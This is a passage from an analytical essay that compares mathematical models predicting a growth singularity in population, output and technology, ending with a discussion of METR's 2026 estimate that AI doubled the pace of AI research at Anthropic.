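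Both teams had deliberately avoided comparisons of that kind. Von Foerster's team used world totals to smooth out local fluctuations and migration. Johansen and Sornette defended the choice with an analogy from engineering, where the combined noise of all the tiny cracks in a material predicts its failure better than a close study of any one crack. Demographers usually build up their projections by age group and region instead, and for population their method was better. In 1960 death rates were falling quickly in poor countries while birth rates there stayed high, which kept the world total rising along the hyperbola. But families in much of Europe had been getting smaller since the nineteenth century, and in France for longer still. This change would stop the acceleration, but the world total hid how far it had already gone in some of the richest countries.

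## Curves fitted to output, technology and lists of milestones

World population stopped following a hyperbola when people began to have fewer children, but the world economy kept growing, so a curve fitted to economic output might still hold. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted several such curves to output estimates going back two million years.

### Hanson's growth modes

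Nobody measured world output before about 1800, so the economist Brad DeLong estimated it from population figures. According to Equitable Growth, an economics research group, each extra percentage point of population growth between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War went with about $1,165 more income per person. DeLong assumed that the same relationship held earlier. Hanson used DeLong's series but replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates, partly from genetics, which suggested a population of about 10,000 people two million years ago. This gave him 54 data points.

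The best-fitting hyperbola went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent. A sum of four exponentials had an error of 1.8 per cent. Hanson preferred a third formula, which combines three exponentials and lets each take over from the last either suddenly or gradually. Its error was 1.7 per cent. He called the three growth modes hunting, farming and industry.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Began to dominate |
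|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Some of the improvement over the hyperbola was guaranteed, because a hyperbola has at most three adjustable numbers and the other two formulas have eight each.

On this view, growth stays roughly constant for a long time, then speeds up when a small, fast-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to set the pace for the rest. Hanson gave the example of science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. At that time, world output took around a century to double. Sandberg noted that this was the only model in the survey with several past singularities, in the sense of radical phase transitions.

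To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble earlier ones. Output doubled about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. He also used the brain size of the largest-brained animals, which doubled every 34 million years before human economies existed, about 150 times more slowly than output under hunting. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives a doubling time for the next mode of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

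Hanson estimated the date of the next transition using two rules for how long a mode lasts. Under the first, the industrial mode ends after output has grown as much as it did under hunting or farming, so the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. The second rule counts how many times each mode's own contribution doubled while it dominated, and it gave 2067 and 2075. The comparison with brain growth gave 2072 under the first rule and 2120 under the second. He concluded that the world would probably see a new mode within a century.

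In Hanson's illustration, the new mode arrives with little warning. It first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6 per cent, for example from 3 to 3.2 per cent. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. This growth is still exponential, so output never becomes infinite. An endless series of modes, each about 150 times faster than the last and lasting nine doublings, would make output infinite about five months after the first began, but Hanson thought such a series unreasonable.

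Hanson's forecast is based on only two transitions in the economy, since brain size, as he said, isn't obviously a kind of output. The forecast also depends on his choice of formula. With a sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well, the next doubling time could be from under three weeks to four years, and the dates from the three economic modes were 1963, 2032 and 2066.

Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only a 22-fold increase, because it put the takeover by industry in 2060. This was a fair test of how well the formulas extrapolate a transition that has already started, but it is little evidence of whether they can predict a new one.

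The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, he put the actual doubling time at about 15 years and explained the difference by saying that the transition to industry was only half complete. If so, growth should have reached about 5 per cent a year in 2000 and 5.5 per cent in 2020, and output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Hanson used the 6.3 years to calculate the speed of the next mode. With the observed 15 years, industry is only about 60 times faster than farming, and the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of three months instead of two weeks.

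### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) went back to the hyperbola but allowed for chance. Its series starts in 10,000 BC with four million people living on 400 dollars a year each, or 1.6 billion dollars in total, and ends with 74 trillion dollars in 2019. In a smooth curve fitted to the series, output grows roughly as 1/(2047 − t)^1.79. This implies a feedback exponent of 1.56, so an economy ten times as large has a growth rate about 3.6 times as high.

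Roodman then added random shocks that affect later growth. A plague, for example, reduces output, and the smaller economy then grows more slowly. Of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one had reached infinite output by 3000 BC and others had not reached it by AD 5000. The median date for reaching it was 1527. In simulations starting from the actual economy of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

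Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but he calculated that the chance of escaping it in his equation was 1 in 10^69. He points out that the calculation allows for random shocks and imprecise constants but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

The model fits the historical figures well, with most of them falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model to the data before a given date and used it to forecast the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and all four figures since 1990 were unusually low. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with the past, as in Hanson's account, and recent growth has been slower than the hyperbola implies. The smooth curve gives growth of 6.4 per cent a year in 2019, whereas the average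 since 2000 was about 3.6 per cent. Starting the same equation from the lower rate moves the date at which output becomes infinite to 2068.

A participant in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* suggested a delay of at least 20 to 40 years for a similar reason. Roodman's model treats shocks as independent, but periods of fast or slow acceleration tend to persist, and the world has been in a slow one for decades.

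*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2015) fitted hyperbolas to world and regional output and found no sign of a takeoff from stagnation to growth anywhere. Nielsen therefore saw one continuous curve, whereas Hanson saw separate modes and Roodman saw a curve that the industrial revolution visibly disturbed.

### How good are the ancient figures?

These disagreements are hard to settle because the early figures are poor. Income stayed near subsistence until 1800, so estimates of output before then are essentially estimates of population. For most of the period, the fits to output therefore use the same evidence as the fits to population.

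What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six sets of population estimates and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". In *WEEK 2*, his notes for a graduate course, DeLong (2026) calls the longest-run figures "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single source, and finds very little support for a hyperbolic trend before the industrial revolution. A single change in the speed of growth around that time fits the evidence at least as well.

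An error in the population estimate for AD 1 can turn the early acceleration in growth into a slowdown. Kremer's growth rates are 0.037 per cent a year up to AD 1 and 0.073 per cent from then to 1600. If there were four million people in 10,000 BC, the first rate implies about 160 million in AD 1. With Johansen and Sornette's 300 million instead, and the totals for 10,000 BC and 1600 unchanged, the rates become 0.043 and 0.035 per cent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that its conclusions didn't depend much on the estimates from before 10,000 BC, but the AD 1 estimate falls after that date.

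The modern acceleration is much better established. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution than ever before, whether it accelerated continuously or entered a new mode. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that this alone justifies giving some probability to another acceleration, even for people who trust none of the specific models. That seems right, but it doesn't give a date for a singularity or imply that growth will become infinite.

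### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in recent American statistics, which are far better than ancient population figures. He starts from a model with two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. The outcome depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent, and growth keeps accelerating because capital produces more capital.

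In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive each year, growth took off after about 70 years. Wages rose faster and faster, but workers' share of income fell towards zero. Once capital produces nearly all output, Nordhaus's equations give double exponential growth, so output is finite at every date, although he calls the growth unbounded. The acceleration comes from an improvement that follows a fixed schedule, as in Kurzweil's equation. For practical purposes, Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year.

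*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) replaces this fixed schedule with data that the economy accumulates. With that feedback, output can reach infinity in finite time, even if the returns to data diminish steeply. Capital doesn't have to substitute well for labour across the whole economy at the start, because data eventually makes capital productive enough to take over individual tasks.

Nordhaus tested six predictions.

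| Expected sign of a singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous, with an elasticity close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but it would reach 80 per cent only around 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No, the ratio of capital to output fell slowly |
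| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but it would take over a century to reach 80 per cent |
| Unmeasured progress in computing raises productivity in other industries | No |

In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent, so Nordhaus used that level. He also examined 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929 to see whether spending was shifting towards goods that were quickly getting cheaper. It was shifting slightly away from them, which slowed growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

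The tests show that no such acceleration had begun by about 2014, but they are weaker evidence about the following decades. Nordhaus extended the rise in capital's share in a straight line, but in his own model the rise gets faster as growth speeds up, so the wait would be shorter than he estimated. According to the discussion cited above, he also used fairly short runs of data and a very specific model of technological change. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* accepted that the model had failed but pointed out that other economic models of a singularity are possible. In Hanson's model of machine labour, for example, growth stays ordinary until machines become cheaper than people, so Nordhaus's productivity test would be negative until then.

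The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of the six tests and nine other indicators every month. In July 2026 it reported no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated six indicators neutral, including growth in output and productivity. Four others, including interest rates and electricity generation, gave mild evidence. The remaining two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, gave strong evidence.

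The "strong" ratings need careful interpretation because the lab compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010. A share that had been rising slowly for decades can earn the rating without speeding up recently, and the lab describes both indicators rated "strong" as continuing their historical trends. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output. Self-reproducing machines would probably produce more and more output per unit of capital, so the ratio might eventually fall in a singularity. One of Nordhaus's negative results may therefore not be evidence against a singularity.

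Productivity figures can also mislead in the other direction. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that American output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026, but that overall efficiency grew by only 0.07 per cent after allowing for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. In a 2024 book quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil conceded that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and called this a great economic mystery.

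### Machines and discoveries

Individual technologies can improve much faster than the economy grows. Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. In 1975, François Meyer and Jacques Vallée argued that technologies as different as power generation, transport and typesetting had grown faster than exponentially, and probably hyperbolically. By Sandberg's account, they thought each large curve consisted of many small logistic ones. One kind of engine, for example, improves quickly and then levels off, by which time a better kind has arrived. They expected such growth to end in either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe.

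Rescher's law, named after the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, seems to count against accelerating progress. It states that the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows only as the logarithm of the total investment in science. If the first million dollars of research produces ten major findings and the next million produces one more, the twelfth will take another two million. Exponentially growing investment therefore produces major findings at a constant rate. Second-rate findings may keep pace with investment, and they can be useful.

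The two claims are compatible, because one is about the performance of machines and the other is about the number of discoveries. Each doubling of total investment yields the same number of first-rate findings. If every such finding improves a technology by the same percentage, each doubling multiplies performance by the same factor. Performance is then proportional to total investment raised to some power c, so it grows exponentially if investment does.

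Rescher's law even allows infinite growth. If better technology raises yearly investment in proportion, total investment I grows at a rate proportional to I^c. I then becomes infinite in a finite time if c is above 1, that is, if doubling total investment more than doubles performance. So a count of discoveries can't determine how fast technology will improve without a measure of how much each discovery is worth.

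### Lists of milestones

Some writers have tried to avoid measuring output or performance by listing the great turning points of history and studying the gaps between them. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins proposed an equation for "mindsteps", fundamental changes in how people think, which Sandberg reproduces:

Mₙ = −30,629 + 98,048(1/4 + 1/4² + 1/4³ + … + 1/4ⁿ)

Mₙ is the year of the nth mindstep. Starting from n = 0, the equation gives 30,629 BC, 6117 BC, AD 11, 1543 and 1926. Each gap is a quarter as long as the one before. The next mindsteps fall in 2021, 2045 and 2051, and infinitely many more follow before the end of 2053.

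Hawkins based the equation on five data points. It has three adjustable numbers (the starting date, the scale and the ratio between gaps), so little data remained to test it. The date of the infinity also depends heavily on which events are on the list. If 1950 replaces 1926 as the latest mindstep, and the last two gaps determine the ratio, the date moves from 2053 to 2097.

Like Johansen and Sornette, Laurent Nottale and colleagues used a pattern of accelerating waves. They applied it to the main economic crises of Western civilisation and got a date of about 2080.

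Other lists suggest a slowdown. D. J. LePoire assigned discoveries in physics to fields such as optics and quantum mechanics, and plotted the fraction of each field's discoveries that physicists had made by a given date. The curves were roughly logistic. LePoire then treated some fields as stages in a larger logistic curve with its midpoint in 1925, which would mean that the singularity in physics is already over. But any such curve has to level off, because the fraction of known discoveries must reach 100 per cent by the time the list is drawn up, however many are still to come.

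Robert Aunger identified transitions, from early history to the present, in which new ways of controlling the flow of energy appeared. The gaps between these transitions shrank as a power of time, and Aunger expected the next transition to start around 2010 and last 20 to 25 years. However, the transitions themselves had stopped getting shorter during the last century, which Aunger thought ruled out a technological singularity.

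### Modis and Kurzweil

The best-known dispute over milestones began when Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points from various sources. He needed to measure how much each one mattered to draw a curve through them, so he assumed that the increase in complexity at each milestone is inversely proportional to the time until the next one. For milestones 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the first gap is 900 years and the second is 90, so the second milestone counts ten times as much as the first.

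Modis found that a very large logistic curve fitted the growth of complexity best, which put the present about halfway through the history of the universe. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. In a 2006 reply, Modis objected that the data were not independent, criticized Kurzweil's method, and rejected the general assumption that technological growth is accelerating.

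Modis's curve implies that the increases in complexity should now start to shrink, which by his measure means longer gaps between milestones, whereas Kurzweil's implies that the average gap halves every decade. The record so far is a poor guide to which is right, because data up to the midpoint of a logistic curve like Modis's are hard to distinguish from exponential growth.

Modis's measure makes the most recent part of the curve especially uncertain, and that is the part that could show whether the curve has started to bend. The size of the latest milestone depends on when the next one comes, which nobody knows yet. In the example above, the milestone of ten years ago counts nine times as much as the one before it if the next arrives this year, but the two count equally if the next takes another 80 years.

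Kurzweil's rule that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade can't describe the whole list either. If shifts now come once a decade, the rule implies that 200 years ago they came once in about ten million years. It can apply only to the most recent events on the list, where the choice of events matters most. Even there, the number of shifts per decade grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. It becomes infinite at a finite date if each gap between shifts is a fixed fraction of the previous one, as in Hawkins's equation.

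Modis was right to worry about whether the lists were independent, but the same objection applies to his own curve. Lists that name the same events are not independent evidence if their compilers read the same books. The compilers may also share a bias toward the recent past. Sandberg pointed out that people know more about recent times and find recent events more dramatic.

This bias could produce an apparent singularity without any acceleration. Suppose a historian remembers four great turning points, from about 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before. Continuing the pattern puts the next turning point one year ago and infinitely many more between then and the present. A historian with the same bias writing in 1500 would have placed the singularity in that year.

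Choosing events by hand adds bias, since it is easy to include the ones that fit a pattern and forget the rest, even unintentionally. Sandberg added that people who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try curves that contain one. He thought population series were less vulnerable to these biases, although they don't necessarily track technology. One could test a milestone list by comparing it with lists from a century or more ago, to see whether they also put the climax of history in their own time.

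## How far one changed assumption moves the prediction

Modellers can move the predicted date of the singularity by changing one number in an equation, just as historians can by picking different turning points. Under every rule in the table below, X starts at 1 and initially grows at 2 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The rules differ only in how the growth rate depends on X.

| X grows in proportion to | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 75 | Infinite |
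|---|---|---|---|---|
| X² | 2.00 | infinite | no value | Year 50 |
| X(1 + (log X)²) | 1.73 | 4.75 | 1.3 million | Year 79 |
| X(1 + log X) | 1.91 | 5.57 | 32.5 | Never |
| X^1.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 5.08 | Year 500 |
| X^1.01 | 1.65 | 2.73 | 4.53 | Year 5,000 |
| X | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | Never |

Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.1 postpones the infinity by 450 years, and lowering it to 1.01 postpones it by almost five thousand. Under the 1.01 rule, the growth rate rises only from 2 per cent to 2.02 per cent by year 50. No statistical office could distinguish that growth from the plain exponential in the last row, which never reaches infinity.

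A small error in the exponent matters much less when the exponent is well above 1. If a modeller estimates it at 2 and is off by 0.1 in either direction, the model reaches infinity after 45 or 56 years instead of 50. If the estimate is 1.1, the same error means the model reaches infinity after 250 years or never does. Ord calls feedback loops "exquisitely sensitive to fine differences" near such borderlines, but measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

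Moravec's two logarithmic rules differ only in whether the logarithm is squared. The solution is exp(e^t − 1) without the square and exp(tan t) with it, where t is measured in units of 50 years. The second solution reaches infinity in finite time, but it stays below the first until about year 56, more than two thirds of the way there. This is because log X is below 1 until X reaches 2.72, and squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller. By year 75 the second solution is about 40,000 times higher.

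Ranking the rules by their results in year 75 would also put X(1 + log X), which never reaches infinity in a finite time, far ahead of X^1.1, which does. X(1 + log X) stays ahead for almost all of the 500 years. The power law overtakes it less than 10^−953 of a year before reaching infinity.

### Friction and ceilings

Real processes also lose something to breakdowns, mistakes and maintenance. A contributor to a 1998 symposium on Vinge's essay argued that a simple resistive term of this kind removes any singularity, and that there is always such a term because nothing works perfectly. The claim is easy to test by adding a loss to the equation with p = 2:

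X′ = kX² − dX

Here d is the fraction of X lost each year. When X doubles, the loss doubles but the gain quadruples. So if X starts above d/k, the gain is larger than the loss and pulls further ahead, and X reaches infinity at

t* = −(1/d) log(1 − d/(kX₀))

If k is 0.1 and X starts at 1, X becomes infinite in year 10 without friction. A loss of 5 per cent a year delays this to about year 14. A loss of 9 per cent, which cancels nine tenths of the initial growth, delays it to year 26, and a loss of 9.9 per cent delays it to year 47. At exactly 10 per cent X stays at 1, and at anything higher it shrinks towards zero.

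The growth equation for cities already contained a term like this, for maintenance, and still produced an infinity. To prevent one, the friction must become at least as large as the feedback as X rises. A loss of dX³ would stop growth at X = k/d, but a loss of dX² would only weaken the feedback unless d were at least as large as k. Ord similarly finds that small changes to a growth rule don't usually affect whether it reaches infinity, unless they push growth to zero or below at some point.

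Friction therefore better explains why an explosion might never start. If two systems have identical feedback, one that starts just below d/k will shrink, while one that starts just above it will explode.

A ceiling removes the infinity but has little effect until near the end. The next table uses X′ = kX²(1 − X/K), where K is the ceiling, again with k = 0.1 and X starting at 1.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
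|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 10 | infinite | 184 | 87,000 |
| 10.1 | no value | 984 | 1 million |

With a ceiling of 1,000, X is only 2 per cent below the unlimited curve after nine years. In ordinary logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, so an observer has at least some chance of noticing the limit. In this model, the rate rises until X is halfway to the ceiling, about 18 days after the date when the unlimited curve becomes infinite. Less than three weeks after that, X is within 2 per cent of the ceiling.

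In this example, adding a ceiling moves the main event by about a month, whereas changing the exponent from 2 to 1.1 would move it by 90 years. But limits can take effect earlier. World population began to fall below its accelerating path around 1970, more than half a century before the date in the 1960 equation, because people wanted fewer children. This had nothing to do with how many people the Earth could hold.

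### The dates side by side

The table collects the main dates from the models, including some that their own authors did not accept as forecasts.

| Model | Date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| LePoire, discoveries in physics | 1925 | Physics passes its halfway point |
| Kapitza, world population | 2000 or 2007, depending on the version | The yearly increase peaks |
| Hanson, hyperbola for output | 2004 | Output becomes infinite |
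| Aunger, control of energy | From about 2010 | A transition of 20 to 25 years begins |
| Kremer, main estimate | About 2023 | Population becomes infinite if incomes stay at subsistence |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 13 November 2026 | Population becomes infinite |
| Kendiukhov, self-improving AI | About 2030, as a lower bound | AI's level becomes infinite |
| Yakovenko, plain hyperbola | 2030 | Population becomes infinite |
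| Solomonoff, machine researchers | About 2036 | The research community becomes infinite |
| Roodman, output with shocks | 2047 | Median date for infinite output |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2052, give or take ten years | Population and markets change regime |
| Hawkins, mindsteps | 2053 | The gaps between mindsteps shrink to nothing |
| Hanson, growth modes | 21st century | The economy starts to double within weeks |
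| Nottale and colleagues | About 2080 | The gaps between economic crises shrink to nothing |
| Hanson, supply of capital | Near 2150 | Returns get so high that people invest nearly everything |

Three of the dates at which the curves reach infinity have already passed without it happening. Only von Foerster's team had published its date as a prediction, though, and perhaps not a serious one. Hanson had rejected the hyperbola in favour of growth modes, and Kremer had explained why population growth would slow.

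Several of the remaining dates fall close to 2050, but much of this agreement comes from the formula t* = 1/((p − 1)g) rather than from independent methods. World population and output grew by roughly 2 to 4 per cent a year in the later twentieth century, and the exponents fitted to them mostly lie between 1.5 and 2. Those numbers put the infinity 25 to 100 years after the time of writing. A curve fitted in 1960 or in 2000 will therefore reach infinity at a date that children then alive might live to see, even if growth is about to slow. Hawkins's date doesn't come from a growth rate, but it rests on only five data points.

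### Sandberg's conclusions

Sandberg wasn't surprised that so many models produce explosive growth, since almost any economy of scale makes growth faster than exponential. He thought it mattered more whether models with "a strong mapping to reality" do the same.

Sandberg was cautious about the curves fitted to historical data, because the data are scarce and people easily pick events and equations that suit their beliefs. In the shorter 2011 version, he called the usefulness of the fits "debatable". He also pointed out that they assume a large-scale process already under way. An intelligence explosion might begin only once somebody builds a sufficiently capable machine, in which case centuries of population figures would not be evidence for or against it.

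Some critics object that the whole subject assumes technological determinism. Sandberg replied that nobody calls population models biologically deterministic for leaving out individuals' decisions, and that large-scale trends in technology have often been stable. But the hyperbolic model of world population failed because individual couples decided to have fewer children, so the example supports him less than he intended.

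He drew two conclusions that didn't depend on any date. He thought the "most solid finding" was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, so people who want early warning should look for feedback loops with increasing returns. He also thought the models strongly supported the idea that cheap copying of skilled minds, whether human or artificial, would probably lead to extremely rapid growth.

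A model can be right about the direction of growth even if its date is worthless, so the failure of the dates doesn't by itself refute either conclusion. The finding about small increasing returns has a similar weakness. With an exponent of 1.01 and growth that starts at 2 per cent a year, X is 7.5 times its original level after a century, compared with 7.4 times under plain exponential growth, and nothing radical happens for thousands of years. Small increasing returns matter soon only if growth is already fast. If growth starts at 50 per cent a year, an exponent of 1.1 makes X infinite after 20 years, but at that starting rate even constant returns would raise output almost 150-fold in the first ten years.

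Diminishing returns make the problem worse because they lower the exponent, and the prediction depends on what remains. Suppose better technology helps research enough to give an exponent of 1.3, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts 0.25. That leaves 1.05, and growth accelerates. If the difficulty subtracts 0.35 instead, the exponent is 0.95 and growth slows down. Jones's work shows that this subtraction can be large, and nobody has measured either part to within 0.1. So when the remaining exponent is only slightly above 1, it is hard to tell whether returns are increasing at all.

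Sandberg wrote only that small increasing returns *can* produce radical growth, which is correct as a statement about equations. It is a useful guide to the real world only if the net exponent exceeds 1 by more than the measurement error and growth is fast enough for the difference to matter within a few decades.

The conclusion about copyable minds holds up better because it doesn't require an exponent above 1. Hanson's model of machine workers has diminishing returns to all inputs together, yet growth rises about tenfold. The result depends mainly on two other assumptions, that machines can do nearly every job and that computers keep getting cheaper. People can check both assumptions long before any explosion by looking at what machines can do and what they cost.

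Change can be radical even if the curve of progress keeps its shape. Ord considers AI that makes AI research ten times faster, so that progress follows A(10t) instead of A(t). Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace, with many of the same dangers as an explosion.

### What a doubling at Anthropic can decide

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure a speed-up of this kind at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster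 growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace of improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3. It also had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

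Even if the figure were exactly 2, it would not determine the future pace, because it compares the pace in only two periods. The next table shows four ways a pace that has just doubled could continue. It measures progress by the number of years it would have taken at the old pace.

| What the pace does next | Progress after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
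| Rises each year by as much as the old pace | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Doubles every year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Doubles after every two years' worth of progress | 1.2 | 3.4 | infinite after 17 months |

Only the last rule leads to an infinity, because it is the only one in which the pace depends on the models' progress so far. A pace that doubles every calendar year follows a fixed schedule, like the computing budget in Kurzweil's equation. After six months, the highest and lowest results differ by less than a quarter. After a year, the highest is 1.7 times the lowest, still a smaller ratio than METR's 3 to 1.3. By the time a measurement this rough could clearly distinguish the rules, the infinity predicted by the last one would be only months away.

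The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a serious case for the first row in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), pointing out that OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Its scores then followed a roughly straight line. Anthropic's scores had a similar bend in late 2025, so the company may simply have got the same one-off benefit later. If a compounding loop had caused each doubling in speed, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

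METR partly agrees, writing in its report that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI, but redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of the reasoning. dprkay (2026) replotted the published scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

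If AI did cause the doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as methods, so Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises only as the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

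Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, considers it the most important news about AI risk in years, and finds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic implies steeply diminishing returns. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, and the next doubling needs another tenfold increase, the loop can keep accelerating only if each improvement in the models enormously increases useful research labour.

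Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers how much the result says about each stage of that loop:

- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate gain in capability recently brought a large increase in labour, so this stage is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
- **From more labour to more research.** A twofold speed-up without a matching increase in computing power counts against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to hold back progress almost completely. The shortage could still start to matter later.
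- **From more research to better models.** This looks slightly stronger than before, since some of the recent progress came simply because improvements had become easier to find.

The result therefore makes Davidson considerably more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. The evidence on continued acceleration "still could go either way". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed and stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it covers only the range of capability that Anthropic has reached so far, and Ord shows that returns over a limited range can't establish whether a process will blow up.

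More measurements would help, especially of how the pace changes as models improve while computing power stays the same. But they may not get more precise. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Less explosive rules in the table are worrying too. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerates after that, and doubts that the world could cope with that pace.
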